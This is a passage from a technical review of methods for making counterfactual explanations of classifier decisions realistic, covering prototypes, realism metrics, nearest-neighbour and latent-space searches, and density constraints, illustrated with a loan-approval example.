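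Averages cause a different problem when a class has several clusters. Suppose a lender approves well-paid employees with no savings and retired people with small pensions and large savings. The average approved applicant has a middling income and middling savings, may resemble no real applicant, and might be refused. Choosing a small $K$ usually helps, as the nearest few members tend to come from one cluster, but an applicant halfway between the clusters could still get an average of both. The k-d tree version avoids this because it never averages. Van Looveren and Klaise didn't test such a class directly. When they increased $K$ on the digits, realism improved at first but got worse when the prototype averaged a whole class, which they attributed to members that lie close to other digits.

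### Why the search gets faster

The plain search spends most of its time finding a good value for $c$. If $c$ is too small, the penalty on changes cancels every change, and if it is too large, the changes are bigger than necessary. In Van Looveren and Klaise's tests on handwritten digits, adding the reconstruction penalty cut the average time by 36%, but the saving was very inconsistent. They explain that the penalty counts against unrealistic candidates but doesn't guide the search towards a realistic one. The prototype, which guides the search from the first step, cut the time by 77%.

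A prototype can replace the prediction loss. When only a classifier's outputs are available, a program has to estimate the slope of the prediction loss by raising and lowering each feature slightly, which takes 1,568 predictions per step for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. With a prototype, the program can drop that term and needs only one prediction per step, to check whether the outcome has changed. A hundred steps then took 0.53 seconds instead of 54.64.

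### The experiments, and the scores that came with them

Van Looveren and Klaise needed a way to score realism, and proposed two measures that use further autoencoders. IM1 uses one autoencoder trained only on the new class, $\mathrm{AE}_{\text{new}}$, and one trained only on the original class, $\mathrm{AE}_{\text{old}}$:

$$\mathrm{IM1}=\frac{\lVert x'-\mathrm{AE}_{\text{new}}(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'-\mathrm{AE}_{\text{old}}(x')\rVert_2^2+\epsilon}$$

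The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A value below 1 means that the counterfactual fits its new class better than its old one. IM2 compares the new class's autoencoder with one trained on all the data:

$$\mathrm{IM2}=\frac{\lVert \mathrm{AE}_{\text{new}}(x')-\mathrm{AE}(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'\rVert_1+\epsilon}$$

Lower values are better for both. For the digits, the researchers took 50 test images of each digit, ran every search from three random starts, and set $K$ to 5. Every version included the two terms that keep changes small.

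| Other terms in the loss | Seconds | Steps | IM1 | IM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 | 0.165 |
| Prediction, reconstruction | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 | 0.160 |
| Prediction, prototype | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 | 0.109 |
| Prediction, reconstruction, prototype | 2.31 | 497 | 1.21 | 0.126 |
| Prototype | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 | 0.110 |
| Reconstruction, prototype | 4.01 | 1,116 | 1.19 | 0.127 |

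The prototype accounted for most of the improvement, and adding the reconstruction penalty to it made both scores slightly worse. Even the best version averaged an IM1 above 1, so its counterfactuals still fitted their old class a little better than the new one.

The second dataset described cell nuclei from 569 breast tumours with 30 features each, and the prototypes came from k-d trees. The prototype term cut search time from 2.68 seconds to 0.35, IM1 from 2.07 to 0.94 and IM2 from 0.765 to 0.147. The counterfactuals changed more features, but in a more consistent way. The data include a mean and a worst value for traits such as radius, and the prototype search tended to change such related values together, while the plain search changed only one. The test used only 19 tumours. A third dataset, of census records, illustrated how the method handles categories such as education but produced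 no comparable scores.

Both measures have serious weaknesses. If we fit a one-number autoencoder to the approved applicants in the income example and another to the refused ones, each has the best line through its own group. For (0.5, −1), the approved group's autoencoder has an error of 0.50 and the refused group's has 1.24, so IM1 is about 0.4. For (0.5, 0.5), the errors are 0.038 and 0.013, so IM1 is about 3. The off-manifold point, (0.5, −1), therefore gets a much better score. Both autoencoders rebuild it badly, but the approved group's error is smaller, and the ratio doesn't show how large the errors are.

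Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, found further problems with images:

- An almost completely black image got a better IM2 than a readable 8, presumably because an image with hardly any content is easy to rebuild.
- Two counterfactuals for the same handwritten 1 looked equally realistic, but the 7 scored twice as well on IM1 as the 0. Some digits are simply easier to rebuild than others.
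- Storing pixel values between 0 and 1 instead of −0.5 and 0.5 roughly tripled or quadrupled the IM2 of two methods and raised a third's more than eightfold, although the counterfactuals were the same. Comparing scores between papers can therefore put methods in the wrong order.
- On photographs of faces, three methods of very different quality got IM1 scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.03, and the one whose faces looked most realistic came last.

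They also cite an earlier finding that IM2 failed to pick out images from outside the training data, which is the same (5, 5) problem. *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2019) adds that IM2 depends heavily on the size of the counterfactual's values, because it divides by them. Reporting each fraction's numerator and denominator separately would fix part of this. Researchers still use IM1, for example in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026).

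This matters for the prototype method because these scores make up much of the evidence for it. Van Looveren and Klaise also ran a statistical comparison with real digits of the same class, which mostly rejected the versions without a prototype. Later tests by others are much less favourable. Hvilshøj and colleagues ran the method with its default settings, and a second classifier assigned the results to the new class only about 38% of the time. For the plain Wachter search, the figure was 48% or 73%, depending on the second classifier used.

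*Does Target Class Matter?*, by Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, compared five methods on digits and small colour photographs. The prototype method had the best IM1 on both. On the digits, however, it was the slowest, averaging 111 seconds against 55 for a version of the Wachter search. Its digit images also resembled real members of the target class least, scoring 0.14 while the other methods scored 0.50 to 0.57. Across 22,877 digit counterfactuals, IM1 had almost no correlation (0.014) with this measure of resemblance.

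Part of the gap in speed may come from the set-up, since Kareem and colleagues generated counterfactuals for every possible target digit, while the original experiments let the search pick the nearest. But a method that pulls images towards an autoencoder's representation of a class will naturally score well on metrics computed with other autoencoders. The prototype term probably does help on small tables like the tumour data, but the claim that it makes realistic images is weak.

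### Starting from real cases

A lender can also do without the auxiliary model and search its own files for the nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar past case that got the other outcome. Such a case is known to be possible because it happened, but it may not be typical. As the lender's file grows, the approved applicant nearest to (−1, −1) approaches (0.5, −1), since somebody with that rare profile will eventually apply.

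The more common complaint is that real neighbours differ in too many ways. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, give the example of an app that tells a man he is over the limit for driving. In a good counterfactual, he has the same drinks over an hour and a half instead of one hour and is under the limit. A bad one describes a woman who drank slightly more over three hours on a full stomach. They call a counterfactual good if it changes at most two features, a rule they base on studies of how people learn categories.

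They then compared cases with different outcomes in 20 standard datasets. In nearly all of them, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in two features or fewer. The test was strict, because it counted £30,000 and £30,001 as different incomes, but good pairs were usually still scarce when they allowed small gaps. Their method makes the most of the few that exist:

1. Collect all pairs of past cases that had different outcomes and differ in at most two features.
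2. For a new applicant, find the pair whose refused member is most similar.
3. Copy the features that differ from the approved member, and keep the applicant's own values for everything else.
4. If the classifier still refuses, try the values of the same features from other approved cases, nearest first.

On five datasets, only about 11% of cases had a good counterfactual to begin with. Copying from the best pair raised this to just over 40%, and the fourth step raised it to almost 94%. The new counterfactuals were on average 10% to 20% further away than the natural ones, though choosing the closer result when both steps succeeded made them nearer. Keane and Smyth expect the results to be plausible because every value comes from a real case. They measured coverage and distance but not plausibility, and mixing values from two real people can still produce a combination that no real person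 has.

Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021) designed NICE for businesses that must explain every decision quickly, whatever the classifier. Many of the best classifiers for tabular data are ensembles of decision trees, which have no gradients for a search like Van Looveren and Klaise's to follow. According to *counterfactuals* (2023), a paper on a software package for such methods, NICE finds the nearest correctly classified case with the other outcome and copies its values into the factual case one feature at a time. At each step it keeps the copy with the highest reward, and it stops as soon as the outcome changes. The reward can favour few changes, a short distance or plausibility. NICE always finds an answer because, in the worst case, it copies every value and returns the neighbour itself.

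Suppose the applicant's nearest approved neighbour in the income example is at (0.7, 0.3). Copying the neighbour's income gives (0.7, −1), which the classifier approves, so a search that favours few changes stops there. Both values come from real people, but only about one person in 1,400 lies that far out, which is even rarer than the closest counterfactual. A search that rewarded only plausibility would copy the spending first, because (−1, 0.3) is less unusual. The classifier rejects that point, so the search would then copy the income too and end at the neighbour's own record.

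In tests on 40 datasets, Brughmans and colleagues found the same trade-off. More plausible counterfactuals were further from the original input or changed more features. People may still prefer a typical example, but neither NICE's reward nor IM1 measures their preferences.

### Showing someone another person's record

The plausible answer in that last example is a complete copy of another customer's data. This is harmless with two features, but with twenty, a refused applicant might learn the income and debts of a 43-year-old dentist in the same town, and may well know who she is. Brughmans and colleagues say in their introduction that counterfactuals let firms explain decisions without disclosing private data, but that claim is hard to defend for a method that can return a real record. One of those colleagues, David Martens, later co-wrote a paper on "explanation linkage attacks", which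 *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites.

Mixing the neighbour's values with the applicant's own reveals less, but it produces the unlikely combinations that the lender wanted to avoid, so improving privacy here makes the counterfactual less plausible.

Made-up counterfactuals can leak information too. In a membership inference attack, an outsider tries to work out whether a particular person was in the training data, which can itself be sensitive if the data come from, say, a clinic. One version uses the distance between a case and its counterfactual, because models are often more confident about cases they trained on, so those cases tend to lie further from the decision boundary. *SoK*, a 2026 review of such attacks, reports that on one credit dataset this attack identified 5.13% of the members while wrongly flagging 1% of the others,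 about five times better than guessing. On several other combinations of data and method, it did barely better than chance.

In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and Lautraite (2026) carried out successful attacks using only a set of counterfactuals, without access to the model. They borrowed the attacks from research on synthetic data, reasoning that counterfactuals, like synthetic records, are realistic substitutes for the training data. If they are right, a lender can't solve the privacy problem just by replacing the dentist with an invented person who closely resembles her.

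## Searching in the latent space of a generative model

Penalties and prototypes discourage unrealistic candidates, but the search can still visit any profile and may settle on a strange one if its penalty is low enough. A latent search considers only profiles that a generative model can produce. It changes the short code from which the model builds a profile, decodes the new code and runs the classifier on the result. A generative model can produce new cases that resemble its training data, but whether the profiles are realistic depends on the model.

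### The variational autoencoder

Most of these methods use a variational autoencoder. Its encoder maps each input to a small bell curve in the latent space, with a mean and a spread, whereas an ordinary autoencoder maps it to a single point. During training, the decoder has to rebuild the input from a code drawn at random from that curve. Since all the codes near the mean have to decode to something like the input, a small step in the latent space usually makes a small change to the profile.

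An ordinary autoencoder can scatter its codes with large gaps between them, and its decoder gets no practice at decoding anything from a gap. A variational autoencoder therefore also has a prior, a distribution that the codes should follow, usually a bell curve centred on zero in every latent dimension. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z)\bigr]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\bigr]$$

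where $x$ is the input, $z$ a code, $q(z\mid x)$ the encoder's bell curve for that input and $p(z)$ the prior. The first term rewards the decoder for giving the original input a high probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ, so it penalises codes that stray from the prior. As Pawelczyk and colleagues explain, the whole expression is a lower bound on the log probability that the model assigns to the data.

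In the income example, a simple variational autoencoder with one latent number decodes every code to a point on the diagonal, where income equals spending. It reconstructs the applicant at (−1, −1) almost unchanged, and the search can only move up or down the diagonal from there. The classifier first approves at (0.5, 0.5). Income has to rise by 1.5 standard deviations, the same as for the closest counterfactual, but spending also rises by 1.5, although the classifier ignores it.

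The new profile is very ordinary, since about 88% of people lie at least that far from the centre, compared with 0.35% for (0.5, −1). But the decoder can produce (5, 5) just as easily, so something else has to keep the search away from extreme values.

### REVISE

One of the first such methods for recourse was REVISE, which Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, built for any classifier whose score has a computable slope. Ideally, they would find the nearest approved profile whose density is above some threshold $\gamma$:

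$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=1,\;\; p(x')>\gamma$$

Since nobody knows the true density $p$, they replace the candidate $x'$ with the decoder's output $G(z)$ and minimise over codes:

$$\min_{z}\;\ell\bigl(f(G(z)),1\bigr)+\lambda\,d\bigl(x,G(z)\bigr)$$

The first term is the prediction loss and the second is the distance from the factual, as in the Wachter search. The density threshold has gone, because the method relies on the decoder to produce only likely profiles. (Other methods keep the threshold as an explicit constraint.) The search then works as follows:

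1. The encoder turns the factual into a starting code.
2. The program decodes the current code, gets the classifier's score, and works out which small change to the code would reduce the loss most.
3. It makes that change and repeats the second step until the classifier approves the decoded profile.
4. It lists every feature in which the decoded profile differs from the factual.

Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on credit card clients whom a classifier expected to default. For one client, an earlier method designed for linear classifiers proposed raising the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 and changing marital status. With the same kind of classifier, REVISE changed seven features, cutting the months of high spending from six to almost none and the months overdue from twelve to about one. Across all clients, REVISE typically changed nine features, while the earlier method changed two.

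They reasonably consider such enormous payments unrealistic, but a client also can't reduce the number of months they have already paid late.

When Joshi and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a neural network, the same client's counterfactual had a largest bill of 1,549 over the past six months and a latest bill of 2,060. They point out that this is impossible, since the latest bill can't exceed the largest. The client's real record was consistent, with a largest bill of 2,240 and a latest bill of 2,050, so the decoder introduced the error. Joshi and colleagues suggest that searching over the original features would solve this, because the program could then enforce such rules directly and use an autoencoder only as a penalty.

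They also adapted REVISE to models that estimate the effect of a treatment, and tested it on records of twin births. For a baby who died within a year, one counterfactual removed three medical risk factors but added a fourth, diabetes. Nothing in the loss prevents this, and if two conditions share a latent dimension, removing one can introduce the other.

### C-CHVAE

Pawelczyk and colleagues independently developed C-CHVAE for tables that mix amounts, counts and categories. Unlike REVISE, it needs only the classifier's predictions, so it also works with decision trees.

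The method *conditions* on features that nobody can change, such as age. Its autoencoder learns the distribution of the changeable features given the fixed ones, and its decoder receives the applicant's real age and returns only the rest of the record. The candidates for a 22-year-old therefore reflect the incomes and debts of people aged 22. A program that decoded a complete record and then replaced its age with the real one could easily pair a 22-year-old with the finances of a 50-year-old.

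The decoder also uses a suitable distribution for each kind of feature, such as a Poisson distribution for the number of late payments and a log-normal one for income, so it can't return a negative income.

To find a counterfactual, the program encodes the applicant and draws random codes from a thin shell around the applicant's code. It decodes them and runs the classifier on each result. If the classifier rejects them all, the program tries a slightly larger shell. As soon as the classifier approves some, the program returns the one whose code is nearest to the applicant's. It measures this distance in the latent space, which avoids having to decide how far apart two occupations are. The search ends without a counterfactual if the codes leave the range of values that the training cases occupy.

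In the first test, the data consisted of 10,000 points in three round clusters, and the classifier approved any point whose second feature exceeded 6. For points in the lower right cluster, two smallest-change methods raised only the second feature, so their counterfactuals landed in an empty corner of the plot, the same mistake as (0.5, −1) in the income example. Most of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals landed inside the clusters.

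With linear classifiers on both credit datasets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC, C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were less often outliers and more often connected to real approved cases than those of the three rival methods. On Give Me Some Credit, the gap in the outlier score reached 20 percentage points.

They also measured how difficult the changes would be. If $Q_k(x_k)$ is the share of people whose value for feature $k$ is no higher than $x_k$, the two measures are the total and the largest shift in percentiles:

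$$\sum_k \bigl|Q_k(x'_k)-Q_k(x_k)\bigr|\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_k \bigl|Q_k(x'_k)-Q_k(x_k)\bigr|$$

In the income example, moving from −1 to 0.5 takes someone from the 16th percentile to the 69th, a shift of 53 points. For the closest counterfactual, the total shift and the largest shift are both 53 points. For (0.5, 0.5), the largest shift is still 53 points, but the total is 107.

C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were harder to reach by these measures. On Give Me Some Credit, both the total and the largest shift were greater than for the other methods, and on HELOC the main drawback was a larger shift in a single feature. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off, in which counterfactuals that agree better with the data are harder to reach.

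The total probably overstates the effort required, because it treats every change as a separate effort. Someone whose spending rises naturally after a pay rise doesn't have to work for the second 53 points. The larger shifts in single features are more convincing evidence, because this objection doesn't apply to them.

A later comparison seems to contradict the finding. Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues (2024), in *TABCF*, ran REVISE, C-CHVAE, the Wachter search and DiCE on five financial and census datasets, with 1,000 unseen cases from each:

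| Method | Valid counterfactuals found | Average change in numerical features |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter search | 92% | 4.18 |
| DiCE | 93% | 2.12 |
| REVISE | 54% | 2.44 |
| C-CHVAE | 97% | 0.43 |
| TABCF | 99% | 1.17 |

C-CHVAE made by far the smallest changes to numerical features. However, the measure excludes categorical features, which the Wachter search in this test could not change, so that search had to rely on numerical changes alone. On Give Me Some Credit, C-CHVAE changed 61% of the categorical features. The test also compared C-CHVAE with different methods than the original experiments did. The comparison therefore doesn't show that realistic counterfactuals are easier to reach, but it suggests that the amount of change they require depends heavily on the measure and the methods compared.

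On Give Me Some Credit, REVISE found a valid counterfactual for only 13% of cases, while C-CHVAE found one for 96% with the same kind of auxiliary model. C-CHVAE's random sampling apparently found approvals that REVISE's gradient search missed. Panagiotou and colleagues used a shared software library for all the rival methods, so some of the failures may come from that implementation.

### When decoding changes the applicant

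A latent search starts from the decoded version of the factual, and an autoencoder rarely rebuilds an input perfectly. Suppose another applicant in the income example is at (0.3, 0.9). She is not unusual, since about a third of people lie at least that far out. The one-number autoencoder from the previous section encodes her as 0.6 and decodes her as (0.6, 0.6). The classifier already approves that profile, so the search stops immediately. The lender then tells her to raise her income by 0.3 and cut her spending by 0.3, mostly because of the autoencoder's error, when an extra 0.2 of income would have been enough.

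REVISE's results on credit card clients may include a large reconstruction error. As Joshi and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.00001 to 10, the average distance moved in the latent space grew about seventyfold, while the distance between client and counterfactual stayed between 3,607.4 and 3,607.9. The pattern was the same with a neural network as the classifier. Since the distance between client and counterfactual barely changed, most of it was probably the gap between the client and the decoded client, present before the search began. Joshi and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, which could be settled by publishing each factual's reconstruction error alongside the distances.

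*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2022) removes the gap by using a normalizing flow, a neural network that runs in both directions. Its latent space has as many dimensions as the input, and every input has exactly one code, which decodes to exactly that input. Training makes the codes of real cases follow a bell curve. An autoencoder removes the gap only if its training is perfect and its latent space has exactly as many dimensions as the data manifold.

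However, a flow can also represent (0.5, −1), because it has a code for every possible input. It keeps the search near real cases in a different way, by changing the direction of each step. For the income example, the ideal flow is a change of coordinates that turns the long, narrow cloud into a round one. One can show that following the slope of the classifier's score in those coordinates moves the applicant in proportion to

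$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix holds the variances and correlation of income and spending, and the vector (1, 0) means that the classifier uses only income. Each unit of extra income therefore brings 0.9 units of extra spending, and the search ends at (0.5, 0.35). This point is close to the autoencoder's answer and almost as typical, since about 86% of people are at least as far from the center of the distribution. The applicant at (0.3, 0.9) now starts from her true position and needs only 0.2 more income.

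The main practical drawback of a flow is its memory use, because every layer has to be as wide as the input. This is a serious problem for large images but hardly matters for a loan application with twenty features.

### Categories and rare values

Classifiers usually receive a category such as occupation as a list of 0s with a single 1 marking the right entry. A gradient search makes small changes, such as raising "teacher" from 0 to 0.1. Panagiotou and colleagues found that the usual implementations round these lists after every step, which turns the 0.1 back into 0, so the occupation never changes and the search changes numerical features instead. On census data, 94% of the features that DiCE changed were numerical, and REVISE and C-CHVAE relied heavily on capital gains and losses.

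C-CHVAE takes no gradient steps, so rounding can't explain why it changes numerical features more often than categorical ones. The reason may be that its random search can alter a number slightly with a small change to the latent code, but needs a larger change to replace one category with another.

TABCF uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to learn how the features of a record depend on one another. Its decoder uses Gumbel-softmax, which gives the classifier one definite category but calculates the slope from a smooth mixture of categories. Small steps can then add up until a category such as occupation changes. The loss penalises distance in both the original features and the latent space.

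On the census data, TABCF used both kinds of feature about equally often. Panagiotou and colleagues measured the validity of the counterfactuals and the number and size of their changes, but not their plausibility, so it is unclear whether the counterfactuals are also more realistic.

The decoder can also lose rare values. If one applicant in 200 has been bankrupt, a decoder that returns "never bankrupt" for everybody gets this field right 99.5% of the time, and the few latent numbers can then describe features that vary more. For an applicant who has been bankrupt, decoding her record would erase the bankruptcy, and her counterfactual would suggest that it mattered even if the classifier does not use it. Conditioning on the bankruptcy, as C-CHVAE does with age, would prevent this.

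Extreme values also shrink when reconstructed, because the prior pulls codes towards zero. In the income example, the best linear variational autoencoder with one latent number reconstructs (3, 3) as about (2.84, 2.84).

There is some indirect evidence that autoencoders reproduce categorical features poorly in practice. In *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on artificial records generated by their autoencoder and tested them on real records. For two datasets with only numerical features, accuracy was less than three percentage points below that of classifiers trained on real records. For census data, where seven of the thirteen features are categorical, it was about thirteen points below. They say that autoencoder methods in general work less well when many features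 are categorical, although their test can't show which values were missing from the generated records.

### Holes and sudden boundaries

A decoder returns a profile for every code, including codes in regions with no real cases. The codes of the well-paid employees and the retired savers from the previous section might form two separate clusters, and a code halfway between them could decode to a type of person found in neither group. C-CHVAE's stopping rule doesn't exclude such codes, because it only checks that a code lies between the lowest and highest training values.

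The prior is supposed to close the holes by pushing all the codes into one cloud. But if it pushes too hard, the codes of different people overlap and can't be told apart when decoded. Panagiotou and colleagues prioritized accurate reconstruction and reduced the weight on the divergence term from 0.001 to 0.00001 during training, which reduces the error in the decoded factual but makes holes more likely.

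Even small holes can trap a gradient search, for a reason that Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022) found with handwritten digits in *Clarity*. They drew straight lines in the latent space between digits of different classes and plotted a classifier's score along them. For 50 separately trained classifiers, the score stayed near zero for much of the way, jumped, and then stayed near one. The jump occurs in the region between the classes, which has no training images, so the classifier can put its boundary almost anywhere in it. The autoencoder has no real images to represent there either, so it squeezes the whole region into a thin layer.

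The classifier's score is therefore almost flat away from the boundary and very steep at it. This gives the search little guidance at first, and then a tiny step changes the output from confidently rejecting the target class to confidently accepting it. The search stops there, often still inside the thin layer, where decoded images don't look like anything recognizable. In one case, REVISE turned a 5 into a symbol that resembled no digit but was classified as a 1 with at least 99% confidence. Averaging the scores of 50 classifiers made little difference.

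This probably matters less for loans than for digits, because approved and refused applicants usually overlap. In the income example, many people have incomes just above and just below 0.5, so the autoencoder has no empty region to compress. It could matter for a medical dataset in which people with and without the disease form well-separated groups. The flat slopes might also explain some of REVISE's failures in the test by Panagiotou and colleagues, although they didn't investigate this.

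Theobald and colleagues solve the problem by training the classifier on the latent codes, where its score changes much more gradually. This gives better images and faster searches. But it replaces the classifier, so a lender can't use the method to explain decisions its existing model has made.

Jiang and colleagues organise the latent space around the classifier's decisions without changing the classifier. They train their autoencoder on the outcomes that the classifier predicts and assign each outcome its own set of bell curves, five in their experiments. The centre of each curve decodes to a typical profile. Their search method, LAPACE, draws a straight line from the applicant's code to the centre of each curve for the approved outcome, decodes points along the line, and runs the classifier on them. The search doesn't rely on slopes in the classifier's output, so flat regions and sudden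 jumps can't stop it. Each path ends at an approved profile provided that the classifier accepts the decoded centre, which it always did in their tests.

An applicant can choose any approved point on these paths. If the income example had a single approved centre at the average approved applicant, (1.14, 1.03), and decoding kept straight lines straight, the first approved point on the path would be about (0.5, 0.42). The last would be the centre itself, which requires much more income than necessary. In tests on credit, wine, census and reoffending data, the method scored better for plausibility than all five rivals, and the last points on its paths remained valid for every retrained classifier.

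Those last points also don't change at all when an applicant's data change slightly, but only because everyone gets the same ones, so they are much less useful than the first approved point. Jiang and colleagues also added a way to correct the codes when a profile breaks a user's rules, for example by exceeding a maximum value. This correction found a valid counterfactual for every applicant, but so did simply overwriting the values that broke the rules.

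Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, also avoid the classifier's slope. They use flow matching, which trains a network to carry random noise gradually towards real codes. For a random starting point $z_0$ and the code $z_1$ of a case that the classifier puts in class $c$, the program picks a point $z_t=(1-t)z_0+tz_1$ on the line between them and trains the network $v$ to predict the direction of travel:

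$$\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert v(t,z_t,c)-(z_1-z_0)\bigr\rVert^2$$

(The full version adds a little noise to $z_t$.) To change a digit, the program first runs this process backwards with the current class as $c$, which removes the features typical of that class. It then runs the process forwards with the desired class, which adds the features of that class. Running only part of the way in each direction mixes the two classes, and the program repeats these partial runs until the classifier's prediction changes.

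On handwritten digits, this method produced the desired outcome 98.7% of the time, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search in the latent space. Cao and colleagues measured similarity by comparing each counterfactual with the autoencoder's reconstruction of the digit instead of the original, so their measure didn't count any distortion the autoencoder introduced in reconstructing it. They tested only images but expect the method to work for other data.

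### Measuring distance along the data

Equal steps in a latent space can produce very unequal changes in a person's circumstances. Suppose a decoder turns a code $z$ into an income of £30,000 × $e^{0.5z}$. Moving from 0 to 1 raises the income by about £19,500, while moving from 2 to 3 raises it by about £52,900. A search that measures distance between codes treats the two raises as equal.

The remedy is to measure each step by its effect on the decoded profile. If $J(z)$ is the matrix of slopes that describes how every feature responds to a small change in every latent number, the squared length of a small step $\Delta z$ is

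$$\Delta z^{\top}J(z)^{\top}J(z)\,\Delta z$$

The matrix in the middle changes from place to place, so mathematicians call the latent space curved. The shortest route through it is a geodesic, which may look bent in a plot of the codes. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that corrected each gradient step in this way but still moved one step at a time from the factual.

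Their own method, PCG, optimizes an entire path. It starts with a path from the factual to a real member of the desired class and bends it until it is as short as possible. It then moves the far end closer to the factual while keeping that end in the desired class according to the classifier. Starting from a real member makes the search less likely to get stuck at the first odd point the classifier accepts.

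The method measures distance with the internal features of an image classifier trained to resist tiny changes designed to fool it, because distances in these features match human judgements of similarity better than distances in pixels do. Loan records have no obvious counterpart, so someone would have to decide which differences between borrowers matter, and the choice of distance would again determine the explanation.

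### Realistic profiles that fool the classifier

Classifiers make mistakes even on ordinary cases, so they can misclassify a candidate that lies on the data manifold. On pictures of animals, the two step-by-step methods that Zaher and colleagues tested changed the classifier's answer 96% and 94% of the time, but scored only 0.03 and 0.05 on a measure of whether the new picture sat among real members of the desired class. PCG scored 0.74, though the measure relies on the same kind of image features that PCG uses in its search.

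Cao and colleagues provide independent evidence from photographs of galaxies. They trained a weak classifier on a fifth of the data, generated counterfactuals for it, labelled them with the class the classifier now assigned them, and added them to the training data. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.7%. When they pushed the counterfactuals further into the desired class before adding them, accuracy rose to 82.4% instead. Presumably many of the first set had crossed the classifier's boundary without becoming galaxies of the class it assigned them.

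The same can happen with loans. Suppose the classifier in the income example mistakenly approves a small pocket around (−0.5, −0.5). A latent search that moves up the diagonal from (−1, −1) stops there and returns an ordinary profile. The autoencoder can produce this profile because it was trained on everyone's records, not just those of good borrowers. The advice would fail only if the lender corrected the error before the applicant reapplied.

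An auditor would want to see this counterfactual, because the pocket affects decisions about ordinary people. A method that continued towards the typical approved applicant would give more reliable advice but would not reveal the pocket.

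## Density thresholds and density penalties

A latent search relies on its decoder to produce realistic profiles but doesn't measure how common they are. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, keep the density threshold that REVISE drops, but apply it to the density of the desired class. They define a plausible counterfactual as the closest valid point where that class has a density of at least $\delta$.

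A density threshold rejects every candidate whose density is below $\delta$, however close it is, and does not favor higher density among the rest. It applies only to the end point, whereas FACE also uses the density along the path to that point.

### Making the search tractable

Artelt and Hammer estimate the density with a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, shape and share of the cases. Mixtures are flexible but hard to search, because the region where the density exceeds $\delta$ can consist of separate pieces, and a search can get stuck in the wrong one.

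The difficulty disappears if the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. When the region and the distance are both convex, any solution that can't be improved by a small step is the best one overall, and standard solvers find it quickly. A single cloud gives a convex region, an ellipse or its equivalent in more dimensions. Artelt and Hammer therefore replace the mixture's sum with its largest term:

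$$\hat p(x)=\max_j\;\pi_j\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_j,\Sigma_j)$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the share of cloud $j$, $\mu_j$ its centre and $\Sigma_j$ its shape. A point now passes if at least one cloud gives it enough density by itself, and for cloud $j$ the condition becomes

$$(x'-\mu_j)^{\top}\Sigma_j^{-1}(x'-\mu_j)+c_j\le-2\log\delta$$

The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the cloud's centre, and $c_j$ is a constant that depends on the cloud's size and share. The program solves one convex problem per cloud and keeps the closest result.

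The approximation is stricter than a threshold on the full mixture. A sum of $m$ positive terms is at least as large as its largest term and at most $m$ times as large, so every accepted point also reaches $\delta$ under the full mixture, and every rejected point has a density below $m\delta$. The classifier's condition must also be tractable, which rules out neural networks but allows linear models and decision trees.

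Artelt and Hammer tested the method on five datasets with softmax regression and a decision tree. They set $\delta$ to the median density of the target class's training cases. The table gives median results before and after adding the constraint, with log densities from a separate estimator.

| Data | Softmax, log density | Softmax, distance | Tree, log density | Tree, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
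| Iris | −34.55 → −0.75 | 1.80 → 4.06 | −40.55 → −0.73 | 1.19 → 4.06 |
| Digits | −164.03 → −112.40 | 36.74 → 110.10 | −170.25 → −110.48 | 36.69 → 114.78 |
| Wine | −82.31 → −37.58 | 5.19 → 49.59 | −102.44 → −34.38 | 3.92 → 66.92 |
| Breast cancer | −46.52 → −27.00 | 33.26 → 81.47 | −43.44 → −25.55 | 0.01 → 22.27 |
| House prices | −39.51 → −38.12 | 5.00 → 9.54 | −40.49 → −37.84 | 0.01 → 14.92 |

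Density rose in every case, and a search took about 70 milliseconds instead of 30. But the counterfactuals were much further from the original inputs, by a factor of about two to ten with softmax regression. The trade-off was worst for house prices, where the distance nearly doubled but the density rose only fourfold, compared with a factor of several hundred trillion for iris.

Artelt and Hammer also prove that the choice of classifier sometimes doesn't affect the counterfactual. If a classifier assigns the desired class to the closest point in the dense part of that class, removing the validity requirement doesn't change the result. All classifiers that assign the desired class to this point therefore have the same counterfactual. Artelt and Hammer suspect that this happened with the iris and digits datasets, where the constrained distances hardly differ between the two classifiers.

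In the income example, suppose that only people with incomes of at least 0.5 repay their loans, and the lender estimates the density from people who repaid. If its classifier is more lenient and approves incomes from 0.3, a rejected applicant's counterfactual income is still 0.5. Estimating the density from people the classifier approves would fix this.

### The income example under different rules

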